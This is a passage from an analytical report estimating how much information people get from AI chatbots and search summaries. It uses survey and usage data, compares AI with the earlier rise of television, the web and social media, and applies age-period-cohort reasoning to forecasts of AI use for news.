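How the conversations became public matters more than labelling errors. In WildChat, the largest dataset, people got access to ChatGPT by agreeing to the release of their conversations, and 3.3% of the conversations touched on politics. The figure was 3.9% for LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a website where people compare models, and 18.7% for ShareChat, which consists of conversations that users published through a link. ShareChat makes up 3% of all the conversations but about one in seven of the political ones. People presumably share conversations they think will interest others, and they may not mention worries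 about money or health if they know a conversation will become public. Zu therefore does not present any of the three rates as an estimate for AI users in general.

Zu cites Meta's reports that political content made up about 6% of what American users saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and less than 3% in a later analysis. This suggests that AI conversations are about as political as a Facebook feed, which few people would call free of politics. The comparison is rough because Meta counted posts seen and defined political content more narrowly.

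The measured share of AI use that is political also depends on the unit counted. In WildChat, politics appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message but in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Political conversations tend to be longer, so politics probably makes up a larger share of reading time than of conversations. The political share of conversations also varies by region, from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa. Zu suggests that people may turn to AI for political information where other sources are scarce, censored or distrusted, but also that early users in poorer countries may be unusually interested in politics. If the first explanation is right, surveys of rich democracies understate how much AI matters for political beliefs elsewhere.

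### AI answers in search, and what people click

AI summaries probably put AI-written information in front of more people than assistants do, but they are harder to count. Only the search companies know how many searches produce a summary. Outsiders can run an audit by sending the same list of queries from many countries and counting the summaries that come back, but the result depends on the list. The Reuters Institute found that Google in the UK shows links to reporting instead of summaries for searches directly about the latest news, but provides summaries for background questions on the same events. An audit would therefore find few summaries if its queries were the day's headlines, and could find many if they were about history or cookery. The result also depends on the country. In March 2026, France was the only country in the Digital News Report that still lacked Google's summaries.

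People also come across AI-written text by accident outside search. In the Reuters Institute's autumn survey, 25% of respondents had seen AI summaries on their devices in the past week, and 21% had seen them in social media or messaging apps. Many of them will also be among the 57% who saw one in search.

People depend less on an AI answer when they also open the original source, because this gives them a second information episode that AI did not write. In the Digital News Report, 19% of all respondents always or often click through to news sources from search, and 17% do so from social media. The share who do so from chatbots is 1% in the UK and 8% in South Korea. These shares are low mainly because few people use chatbots for news. Among those who do, roughly four in ten always or often click through.

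That is higher than the rate for AI summaries. In 2025, the Reuters Institute asked people who had seen AI answers in search how often they followed the links in them. A third said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. People who choose to get news from a chatbot are mostly keen followers of news, so it makes sense that they check sources more often than people who came across a summary while looking for something else. Both figures are probably too high, because people like to think they click on sources.

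The reasons for clicking also differ. Wanting more detail was the most common reason everywhere, but chatbot users mentioned it less often (51%) than users of search (59%) or social media (60%), and were more likely to want to verify the news or find out about the source. They may have good reason to check, since Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate.

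### An episode share for search questions

No survey or log measures the episode share directly, but for questions that people look up, a rough estimate is possible. It starts from OpenAI's ratio of about 20 search-like ChatGPT queries for every 100 Google searches. Suppose that half of the Google searches show an AI summary and that people read half of the summaries they are shown. Both halves are assumptions. People then read an AI-written answer on 20 occasions with ChatGPT and on 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 occasions with Google, out of 120 in all:

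**(20 + 25) / 120 = 37.5%, or about 38%**

More generally, the episode share is (*q* + 100*sr*) / (100 + *q*), where *q* is the number of ChatGPT queries per 100 Google searches, *s* is the share of searches that show a summary, and *r* is the share of those summaries that people read. The next table keeps *q* at 20 and varies *s* and *r*.

| Searches that show a summary | A quarter of summaries read | Half read | Three quarters read |
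|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 27% | 32% |
| 50% | 27% | 38% | 48% |
| 75% | 32% | 48% | 64% |

The right-hand column is the least likely. Three in ten Americans told Pew they don't read AI summaries, and those who do must skip some, so for people to read three quarters of summaries overall, the non-readers would have to search very little. The other columns range from 22% to 48%. Even if nobody read any summaries, ChatGPT alone would account for 20 of the 120 occasions, or 17%.

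OpenAI's ratio of 20 to 100 is also uncertain, but a British survey suggests it is plausible. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* reports that YouGov found 85% of people who search online had used a search engine in the past 30 days, and almost a third had used an AI assistant. For ChatGPT to receive 20 queries for every 100 that Google receives in a population like that, each assistant user would have to send it about half as many queries as each search engine user sends to Google. That seems high for occasional users but not for daily ones. If the true ratio were 10 to 100, the central estimate would fall from 38% to 32%. If other assistants together received half as many search-like queries as ChatGPT, the estimate would rise to 42%. The estimate is therefore less sensitive to OpenAI's figure than to the two assumptions about summaries.

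This estimate is worth refining where data allow. Many people type a website's name into Google just to get there, and such a search is not an information episode. If 30 of the 100 searches were of this kind, and nobody read a summary in any of them, excluding them would make the share 45 out of 90, or 50%. Counting the pages people click through to lowers the share. If everyone who did not read a summary opened one web page, and a third of those who did read one also opened a page, there would be about eight extra episodes without AI. With all 100 searches included, the share would then fall to 35%.

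AI may also have written the pages themselves. According to an analysis cited by Xinhua, AI had mainly generated about half of the web articles in a sample by the end of 2025, up from about 1% in early 2020. Search engines and readers don't choose pages at random, so the fraction among pages that people open could be far lower. If it were one in ten, AI would have written 7.5 of the 75 pages that people read without a summary, and the share would rise from 38% to 44%.

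An estimate of roughly a quarter to a half for search questions is much higher than any plausible share for everything people learn, because it leaves out television, conversation and social media feeds, which reach people without a search. Suppose people look something up in one in five of the episodes in which they get information on a subject, and AI writes nothing in the other four. A 38% share of searches would then be less than 8% of all episodes. For cooking, where people look up much of what they want to know, searches might make up half of all episodes, and AI's share would be about 19%. For an election campaign, searches might make up a tenth, and AI's share would be about 4%.

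## What the shifts to television, search and social media suggest

A forecaster predicting how far AI will spread as a source of information can start with a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to predict a new one. The obvious cases are television, the web, search engines and social media. Each became an ordinary way to learn about the world within a few decades. Pollsters asked people about each one as it spread, but they often changed the question, so comparisons between the four are rough. The longest-running polls are American and are mostly about news.

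### Four earlier shifts

Television spread quickly through American homes. Nielsen, the audience measurement company, estimated that 9% of households had a set in 1950 and 56% in 1954. News habits took longer to change. In 1959, the polling company Roper began asking Americans where they got most of their news, and let them give more than one answer. That year, 57% named newspapers and 51% named television. Television took the lead in 1963, when 53% still named newspapers.

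The web took much longer to become a main source of news. Pew Research Center's *Internet Gains on Television as Public's Main News Source* (2011) reports two decades of answers to a similar question, which allowed up to two answers. The share naming the internet was 6% in January 1999, 10% in February 2001 and 41% in December 2010. It had reached 50% when Pew asked again in 2013, so the rise from 10% to 50% took about twelve years. Over the same period, newspapers fell from 40% to 28%, but television fell only from 76% to 69%, and radio gained.

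The climb was also uneven. The internet's share stayed between 20% and 24% from late 2004 to September 2007, then jumped to 40% by December 2008. A forecaster in late 2007 could reasonably have concluded that the internet had levelled off at about a quarter of the public. AI may be going through a similar pause. The use of chatbots for news did not grow between early 2025 and early 2026 in the US, the UK, France or Germany, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), but one flat year is weak evidence that growth has ended.

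Americans went back to television for news after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Just before the attacks, 13% named the internet as a main source of news. In mid-September, when Pew Research Center asked where they were getting most of their news about the attacks, only 5% named the internet, while 90% named television. A survey taken during a war or a disaster may therefore be a poor guide to where people get their news in ordinary weeks.

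Search engines have no comparable series because they spread along with the web. Pew found that 52% of American adults already used them in January 2002, and 73% did ten years later. Search mostly sent people to websites, so it helped that older channel more than it competed with it.

Social media grew as a news source about as slowly as the web had. In the US, 27% of people used social media and video networks for news in a given week in 2013. The Suriname Times reports that the share had doubled to 54% by 2025, when it passed television (50%) and news websites and apps (48%) for the first time.

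| Shift | Measure (US) | Earlier level | Later level | Time taken | The older channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print to television | Households with a set | 9% (1950) | 56% (1954) | 4 years | 57% named newspapers as a main news source in 1959 |
| Broadcast to web | Adults who named the internet as a main news source | 10% (2001) | 50% (2013) | 12 years | Television fell from 76% to 69% |
| Web to search | Adults who used search engines | No early figure | 52% (2002) | Unknown | Search sent readers to websites |
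| Search to social media | People who used social media or video networks for news weekly | 27% (2013) | 54% (2025) | 12 years | Television was still at 50% in 2025 |

Social media and video networks also took the lead across the 48 markets of the Digital News Report in 2026, reaching 54%, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news websites and apps. Their own share had fallen slightly from 56% in 2021, according to figures given by Press Gazette, but they took the lead because television and news websites had fallen much further, from 64% and 63%. The Reuters Institute describes this "more as a drift rather than a shift".

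Individual networks can still grow quickly while the total share of people who get news from social media stays about the same. In the 12 countries with the longest series, the share using TikTok for news rose from 1% in 2020 to 12% in 2026. Across all 48 markets, 20% of respondents now use it for news. The share is more than half in Thailand and Kenya but only 7% in the UK. The total for all networks hardly moved, so much of TikTok's gain must have come from people who already got news on another network.

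### Replacement and addition

At first, new channels took some of people's time without driving them away from the old ones. Pew Research Center (2006) found that people who got news on the web still spent more time getting it elsewhere. Americans as a whole spent no more time on news than they had a decade earlier, when they had far fewer choices, and just as many skipped the news entirely on a typical day. The time people spent on web news must therefore have come largely from newspapers, radio and television, which most people still used.

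By 2012, 38% of Americans got news from both traditional and digital sources on a typical day, 33% only from traditional ones and 12% only from digital ones, according to Pew Research Center's *In Changing News Landscape, Even Television is Vulnerable*. In 2010, 40% had used only traditional sources and 8% only digital ones. Far more people were adding digital sources to traditional ones than were switching to digital entirely.

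In the 2012 survey, 17 years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, online news reached 39% of adults in a day but made up at most about 27% of the time they spent on television, radio and online news. On the day before the survey, 55% had watched television news, for an average of 52 minutes, and 39% had got news online or on a mobile device, for an average of 40 minutes. Averaged over all adults, that is about 29 minutes of television and 16 minutes online. Radio adds at least 13 minutes, because 33% had listened to radio news and they spent longer on it than online users spent online. Including newspapers would make the online share of time smaller still.

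The Reuters Institute's *The different reasons why television, newspapers, and radio are losing their news audiences* (2026) examines how people stop using a news source. The institute asked people who had not used a source in the past week whether they had ever used it weekly. The adoption rate is the share of people who use a source now plus the share who used to, and the retention rate is current users divided by that total. For television news, 52% are current users and 27% are lapsed, so the adoption rate is 79% and the retention rate is 66% (52/79). Newspapers have an adoption rate of 49% and a retention rate of 27%, so only about 13% of people still read one weekly.

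People who leave a channel don't always replace it. Among those who used to watch television news weekly and stopped, 9% now use none of the news sources in the survey, which include AI chatbots. Others carry on with fewer sources, so a forecaster can't assume that whatever television or news websites lose will go to AI. But AI's share can also rise when people drop another source without replacing it. Someone with ten news episodes a week, one of them from a chatbot, has an AI episode share of 10%. If that person stops watching three television bulletins, the share rises to 14% with no change in how often they use AI.

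### Is AI spreading faster?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) make the most careful comparison of adoption speed. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they surveyed about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, using questions modelled on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984, and found that 39.6% used generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's summary of their earlier results, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), reports that AI reached nearly 40% two years after its first mass-market product, while the internet took about five years and the personal computer about twelve. Smartphones fall between AI and the personal computer, since Pew found that 35% of American adults had one in 2011, four years after the first iPhone, and 56% in 2013.

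AI's lead over the personal computer comes almost entirely from use outside work. At work, 27% of employed people used AI two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25% used a computer three years after the release of the IBM PC. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. Bick and colleagues point to cost as a likely reason, since a computer in 1984 was expensive and many AI products are free. People can also try a chatbot for a few minutes on a phone they already own, without the commitment that buying a computer involved.

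These comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues date the personal computer from 1981, when the IBM PC came out, but acknowledge that three popular computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from 1977, the computer took about 16 years to reach 40%. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The internet could be dated from 1993, when the Mosaic browser came out, instead of 1995, and AI from 2020, when OpenAI first gave developers access to GPT-3. With the earliest date for each, AI took about four years and the internet about seven, so AI is still ahead, but by less.

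How fast AI has spread compared with television depends heavily on when television is taken to have started. Verasight, a polling firm, found that 64% of American adults had used AI in the month before its survey of December 2025 and January 2026, and calculated that AI was spreading about twice as fast as television had in the 1950s. That is about right if television is dated from after the Second World War. If it is dated from 1941, when commercial broadcasting began in the US, AI has spread more than four times as fast, because television didn't reach 65% of homes until 1955. The comparison is also inexact because the usual television figures are for households and the AI figures are for people.

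How far AI has spread also depends on how use is defined. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts US adoption at 62% in May 2026, and reports that nearly 90% of users use AI every week but only a quarter use it every day. That makes about 56% of people weekly users and 16% daily users. Adoption and weekly use have passed the halfway mark, but daily use is less than a third of the way to it. Estimates from the same survey can also differ. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* puts use in late 2024 at 45%, while the working paper put it at nearly 40%.

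Newspaper reports often compare figures that are defined differently. When social media overtook newspapers as a news source in an American survey in 2018, the Associated Press (2018) reported that 16% of people often got news from newspapers, and that 56% had named newspapers in 1991. But the 1991 question was about where people had got their news "yesterday". By that measure, the figure was still 29% in 2012. The decline was real, but the change of wording probably makes it look steeper than it was.

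We can avoid arguing about starting dates by comparing how fast each technology spread once it was already common. American use of generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, or about ten percentage points a year, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Television went from 45% of homes in 1953 to 65% in 1955, also about ten points a year. The internet went from 20% to 60% in five years, or eight points a year. AI's growth was therefore unusually fast mostly in its first two years, and since then it has spread through the US about as fast as television did.

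People widely used television, the internet and social networks years before they relied on them for news. About 60% of Americans were online by 2002, but in January of that year only 14% named the internet as a main source of news, and it took another eleven years to reach half. Half of American adults used a social network by 2011, according to Pew, but half got news from one weekly only around 2025. Television was quicker, with a set in half of homes by 1954 and half of Americans naming it as a main source by 1959. About half of people now use AI, and 1% rely on it mainly for news. Lags of 5 to 14 years would mean half of people relying on it for news in the 2030s, if that happens at all.

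### What the earlier shifts did to beliefs

Old surveys show how many people used a channel, but not how it affected their beliefs, because people who choose a conservative news channel were probably more conservative to begin with. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan addressed this problem in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) by studying the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel that launched in October 1996. Local cable companies decided whether to carry it, and by November 2000 it was available in about 20% of the 9,256 towns in the study. Among towns with similar populations and cable services, which ones had Fox News seemed to be largely a matter of chance.

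They then compared how the Republican share of the presidential vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it. That average includes the many voters who never watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that the channel persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. The effect on the overall vote was small, but they thought it was probably decisive in an election that came down to 537 votes in Florida.

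The effect also seems to have grown. In *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number in the cable line-up. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The second figure depends heavily on their model of how viewers pick channels and change their views, so it could be well off. Still, an evaluation that stopped in 2000 would probably have missed most of Fox News's influence.

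Experiments on social media have found much smaller effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting users during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. For three months, some saw the newest posts first instead of in the order set by Meta's ranking software. This group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers found no significant change in how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics.

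For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stay off one of the platforms for the six weeks before the vote, and compared them with people who stayed off for only one week. Polarisation and turnout barely changed. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump a little, but that result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

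The studies of Fox News and Meta's platforms measured different things, so together they don't show that cable news changes minds and social media doesn't. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared whole towns over four years, so their estimate includes people who never watched Fox News but talked to neighbours who did. The Meta experiments changed what individuals saw for a few weeks or months, but didn't change their friends, their newspapers or the candidates' campaigns. All the participants had also already been using the platforms, often for years.

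The experiments could also have missed a small effect. Suppose an experimenter splits 20,000 people into two equal groups, and half of the people in each would vote Republican anyway. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 1.4 points between the groups. A true effect of half a point, like that of Fox News on whole towns, would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the experimenter reduced the random variation, for example by adjusting for how people had voted before. An effect near the top of the range for Fox News's own viewers would almost certainly have shown up, while one near the bottom might not. So the experiments are evidence against the idea that three months of Facebook's ranking software strongly changes its users' politics, but they are much less informative about small or slow effects.

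Removing an influence may also fail to undo its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, describes a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. Users who switched from a newest-first feed to X's ranked feed moved toward more conservative positions on some issues, but users who switched the other way didn't move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts after it was turned off. If AI assistants work similarly, an experiment that takes them away for a month would find little effect even if the assistants had changed people a great deal. People would keep the habits they had formed while using an assistant, such as reading a newspaper they had switched to on its advice.

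### How far the comparison holds

Nearly all of these series cover news, which is one of the things people use AI for least. People also ask assistants about rashes, tenancy agreements and cooking, which don't depend on recent events. The long lag between use and reliance may not apply to such subjects. Most weekly AI users already get information from AI. The history of news is therefore a reasonable guide to AI's share of political news, but it probably underestimates AI's share of information about health or cooking.

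Search engines and social media mostly select what other people have written, while an assistant writes the answer itself. In this respect an assistant is more like a television channel than a feed, so the Fox News study is more relevant to AI than the Facebook experiments. But Fox News had a consistent slant that viewers could recognise and rivals could attack on air, whereas an assistant may not have one, and each user sees a different answer. The Fox News figures are therefore not an estimate of how assistants affect votes, but they do suggest that a widely available source can change the result of a close election even if it doesn't persuade most of its audience.

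AI can also reach people through channels they already use. Reading a newspaper in 1950 did not expose anyone to television, but a person who searches Google as usual may now get an AI summary. The closest precedent is again Fox News, which cable companies added to packages that people were already paying for. Another precedent comes from social media. Meta announced in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the use of Facebook for news rose in 2026 after years of decline. The Reuters Institute thinks Meta's decision probably contributed. Exposure to AI summaries also depends on a few companies' decisions, so the adoption curves for television and the internet are a poor guide to it.

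The older channels may also be less able to survive alongside AI than newspapers were alongside early television. Television had its own reporters, but assistants and AI summaries depend heavily on text that other people publish. Traffic from Google's ordinary search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat data cited by the Reuters Institute. Publishers expect search traffic to fall by another 43% over three years. AI is probably not the only cause. But if sites close for lack of visitors, AI's influence will grow, because users will have fewer places to find the same information or a correction.

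AI products are also changing much faster than television did. A television bought in 1960 did roughly what one bought in 1950 did, so households that still didn't have one were deciding whether they wanted something familiar. An assistant in 2026 can search the web and work through long documents, which ChatGPT couldn't do when it launched. People who tried an assistant once and gave up may have good reason to come back, so a plateau in AI use is more likely to be temporary than one in television ownership.

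AI's influence on beliefs will be harder to measure than Fox News's, because ChatGPT became available to most of the world almost at once, leaving few comparable places without it. Google's AI summaries are a partial exception. France still lacked them in March 2026, so researchers could track beliefs there and in neighbouring countries before and after the summaries arrive in France. One country provides much weaker evidence than the thousands of towns used to study Fox News, and the French can still use ChatGPT. But a comparison over several years might detect slow changes that a three-month experiment would miss.

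## Separating generational change from change in everyone

Young people get more of their information from AI than older people do. The Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report found that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 used chatbots for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest group. Whether the 17% is a good forecast for the whole population a few decades from now, when today's young people have grown old, depends on why the gap exists.

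### Age, period and cohort

An age effect is a difference due to stage of life. For example, a student can use a chatbot for essays, which a retired person doesn't have to write. A period effect comes from what happens at a particular time and reaches people of every age, as when Google adds AI summaries to its search results. A cohort effect is a difference due to the generation a person was born into. For example, someone who learned at fourteen to look things up with ChatGPT may still do so at seventy.

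One survey cannot separate age effects from cohort effects, because birth year equals survey year minus age. In a 2026 survey, the 21-year-olds were all born around 2005 and the 65-year-olds around 1961, so the survey cannot include a 21-year-old born in 1961. Bell (2020) remarks in *Age Period Cohort analysis* that only a time machine or some kind of ageing technology would break the link.

Repeating the survey helps, since it shows how much use has risen among people of a given age. But it still leaves one unknown too many. Suppose each effect follows a straight line:

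**use = constant + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year**

Replacing birth year with survey year minus age gives:

**use = constant + (*a* − *c*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × survey year**

Repeated surveys therefore reveal only *a* − *c* and *p* + *c*, while the forecaster wants *a*, *p* and *c* separately. In the Digital News Report, use is 12 points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. If the groups are about 44 years apart on average, *a* − *c* is −0.27 points per year of age. Use in the whole population rose from 7% to 10% in a year, and the mix of ages hardly changes in a year, so *p* + *c* is about 3 points per year. All the combinations in this table fit those figures equally well.

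| Assumption | Effect of being a year older (*a*) | Effect of a later survey year (*p*) | Effect of being born a year later (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort effect | −0.27 | +3 | 0 |
| No age effect | 0 | +2.73 | +0.27 |
| No period effect | +2.73 | 0 | +3 |

Bell calls the full set of such combinations the "line of solutions". Following one generation for several years doesn't show which combination is correct either, because it reveals only *a* + *p*, which is 2.73 in every row. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, warn that researchers often wrongly believe such data avoid the problem.

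The missing assumption has to come from outside the data, but it can be a weak one. Fosse and Winship recommend setting bounds, for example by assuming only whether an effect is positive or negative. Here it seems safe to assume that growing older does not in itself make people more likely to get news from a chatbot, and that being born later does not make them less likely to. Then *c* lies between 0 and 0.27 and *p* between 2.73 and 3, so at least nine tenths of the past year's rise was a period effect. We cannot tell from the surveys whether the remaining 0.27 belongs to age or to generation. The answer would hardly change a forecast for next year, but it could greatly change one for 2050.

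Treating these changes as straight lines is a simplification, since use rose by four points among people aged 25 to 34, more than in any other group. Departures from a straight line are easier to deal with, because Fosse and Winship show that repeated surveys can identify them without any extra assumption, but this takes a long series of surveys. Robertson, Ross Arguedas and colleagues (2026) had more than a decade of Reuters Institute surveys for *Understanding Young News Audiences at a Time of Rapid Change*, but did not attempt a cohort analysis because it ideally needs data from a longer period. Surveys about AI and news go back only to 2024.

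### The age gaps so far

The age gap in weekly AI news use stayed at 12 points over a year. Robertson and colleagues put use in 2025 at 15% among people aged 18 to 24 and 3% among those 55 and over, and each group has since gained about two points. The younger group's rate therefore went from five times the older group's to a little over three times. It would be accurate to report either that older people are catching up or that the gap is not closing.

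AI summaries reach further up the age range. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026), 72% of Americans under 30 read them, compared with 68% of those aged 30 to 49, 59% of those aged 50 to 64, and 38% of those 65 and over. Most of the drop comes after 65. Some of the drop may reflect a difference in what people notice, because 14% of the oldest group weren't sure whether they read summaries, twice the share among the youngest. But even if everyone who was unsure read them, the gap between the youngest and oldest would be 27 points.

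The size of the age gap also depends on how people get the product. In 2025, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 in the six countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those 55 and over. ChatGPT accounted for most of the difference. The gap was smaller for Gemini and minimal for Copilot and Meta AI, probably because those are built into products that people of all ages already use. Much of the age gap may therefore exist because younger people are more likely to seek out a new product, rather than because older people are less willing to use one.

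Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do, though the gap is smaller than their reputation suggests. Courthouse News Service's *Survey* (2026) reports that 64% of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which published the survey, reports that 57% had used them to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork and about one in five to get news. Among adults a few months later, 42% used chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. eMarketer's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week* puts teenagers' weekly use at 46%. The Reuters Institute's figure for American adults that summer was 36%, although its volunteer panel probably overstates adults' use.

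Schoolwork complicates any prediction from these figures. A seventeen-year-old who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis for an essay may have no reason to ask about it at thirty. The habit of asking chatbots could still last, but a survey of teenagers cannot show whether it will.

ChatGPT usage records suggest that older adults are also changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of ChatGPT messages than a year earlier in nearly every country. The typical increase was about five percentage points, and in France and Czechia it was more than ten. The data cover only users who told OpenAI their age. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that messages from all age groups grew in the first quarter, so the shift did not come from young people sending fewer messages, at least early in the year. Users under 35 still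 sent the most messages.

Some of this increase comes from people turning 35. Suppose that people aged 18 to 34 send 60% of messages, spread evenly across those 17 ages. Each year, the 34-year-olds and their roughly 3.5% of messages move into the older group, and new 18-year-olds take their place in the younger one. The older group's share would rise from 40% to 42% even if nobody changed their behaviour. The other three or so of the five points must come mostly from older people starting to use ChatGPT or using it more.

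### What cohort replacement adds

Cohort replacement is the change in a population average that comes only from younger people replacing older ones. Suppose that 2% of adults are replaced each year, as some die and others turn 18. If the new adults use chatbots for news at 17% and those who die used them at 5%, the average rises by:

**0.02 × (17 − 5) = 0.24 points a year**

The observed rise was 3 points, more than twelve times what replacement was estimated to add. No plausible correction closes that gap, because even if every new adult got news from chatbots, replacement would add only 0.02 × (100 − 5) = 1.9 points. The same calculation gives similar results for other kinds of AI use.

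| Measure | Youngest group | Oldest group | Replacement adds per year | Observed rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for news, weekly (Digital News Report countries) | 17% | 5% | 0.24 points | 3 points |
| AI summaries in search (US) | 72% | 38% | 0.68 points | 12 points |
| Any generative AI, weekly (six countries) | 59% | 20% | 0.78 points | About 14 points (from 34% to 51% in just over 14 months) |

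In all three rows, generational replacement accounts for less than a tenth of the growth. The row for summaries combines two questions, because the age groups were asked whether they read summaries, while the 12-point rise is in how many people come across them at least sometimes. Only a very large mismatch between the two would change the result.

Over the next five years, generational replacement would add only about one percentage point to the share of people who use chatbots for news. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends almost entirely on what people who are already adults do and on what technology companies put in front of them. Period effects like these can stop within a year or reverse, so a forecaster who mistakenly attributes rapid growth to "digital natives" may expect it to be steadier and harder to reverse than it is.

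Over thirty years, replacement matters much more, because about 60% of adults will be new. It would add about five points if AI use declines evenly with age. Multiplying the annual 0.24 points by 30 gives 7.2, which is too high because, by the 2050s, many of the people who die will come from generations that are middle-aged today and already use AI more than the oldest group does. Even the five-point estimate rests on the untested assumption that today's young people will keep their current habits as they age.

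### Whether the young will keep the habit

If people never changed the news habits they form when young, use of chatbots for news would rise slowly, from 10% to about 11% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The same kind of generational replacement reduced daily newspaper reading. *Why Circulation Keeps Dropping* (Morton, 2002) describes media researcher Wolfram Peiser's analysis of American surveys. Between 1972 and 1996, the share of people aged 18 to 22 who read a paper every day fell from 47% to 18%, while the share among those aged 73 to 77 went from 75% to 78%. Newspapers lost readers largely because older people who read them daily died and were replaced by younger people who had never acquired the habit.

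Generational replacement doesn't fully explain even the changes in newspaper readership. Peiser found that readership was fairly stable from 1982 to 1991, when replacement alone should have kept lowering it. Morton suggests that colour printing and heavy promotion may have helped sustain it. Some years later, Pew Research Center found that readership among Americans under 30, counting online editions, was no lower than a decade before, while it had fallen in every older group as people who had once had the habit gave it up.

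Older people may instead catch up with the young, as they have with social media. Press Gazette quotes the Digital News Report's finding that the shift in news sources "is happening among all age groups". In 2015, Robertson and colleagues report, 21% of people aged 18 to 24 called social media their main source of news. Those people were about 29 to 35 by 2026, when 44% of people aged 25 to 34 gave a similar answer, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The comparison is loose because the surveys covered different sets of countries, but this generation seems to have changed its main source of news well after leaving school. If the young stay at 17% and the oldest group keeps gaining two points a year, the oldest would reach 13% in 2030 and match the young in 2032. The average would be about 15% in 2030 and 17% in 2040.

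Another possibility is that young people will drop the habit as their lives change. Each new generation would then start at 17% and drift down to 5%, and the average would stay near 10% in both 2030 and 2040. No major news channel has clearly followed this pattern. Cinema is probably the closest example, since young adults have long been among the most frequent filmgoers and many go less often once they have children. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. It reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally.

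| If today's young people... | Average in 2030 | Average in 2040 | Oldest group in 2040 | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the habit, and others don't change | 11% | 13% | Between 5% and 17% | Daily newspapers, in reverse |
| keep the habit, and older people catch up | 15% | 17% | 17% | Social media |
| drop the habit as they age | 10% | 10% | 5% | Cinema |

The evidence so far favours catching up. Use has risen in both the oldest and youngest groups, by far more than generational replacement could produce. Young people seem unlikely to drop AI when they leave education. GIJN reports that about one in six people under 35 use chatbots for news, so the share among people aged 25 to 34, most of whom have finished studying, must be close to the 17% among those aged 18 to 24. Individual users also tend to use AI more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026)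 found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though this leaves out anyone who sent nothing in the first four weeks. Six months is a small part of a working life, and no data could yet show whether use drops when people have children or a demanding job at 40.

All three projections fall below the 22% that another four years of three-point rises would produce, because they leave out further growth among the young. A forecaster who expects the recent trend to continue doesn't have to choose among them. Fosse and Winship point out that a straight-line forecast is the same however the analyst divides the trend among age, period and cohort. The choice becomes important once growth slows, because it then determines whether use keeps rising slowly or levels off.

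### Early users are a biased sample

People who already use AI differ from those who don't in more than age. In 2026, the Reuters Institute found that users of generative AI tended to have higher incomes and more education. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those not very interested. Use was also above average at both political extremes, where people tend to follow the news more closely. Trust differs even more, with 44% of chatbot users trusting news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Some non-users will come to trust it after trying it, but others have stayed away because they don't trust it.

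OpenAI found that the share of messages sent by people over 35 grew faster than average in almost three quarters of European countries, while in Southeast Asia it grew only slightly, and in Singapore it fell. An age gap measured in Europe may therefore be a poor guide to Asia, which, along with Africa, has had the fastest relative growth in ChatGPT users.

People who start using chatbots for news later will probably be less interested in news and rely on chatbots for less of it. Suppose the first 10% of people to use chatbots for news get a fifth of their news episodes from them, and everyone has the same number of episodes. The episode share is then 2%. If another 10% join but get only a twentieth of their news episodes this way, reach doubles to 20% while the episode share rises only to 2.5%. A forecaster who assumed the newcomers would behave like the early users would predict 4%.

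## Fitting a growth curve and stating a range

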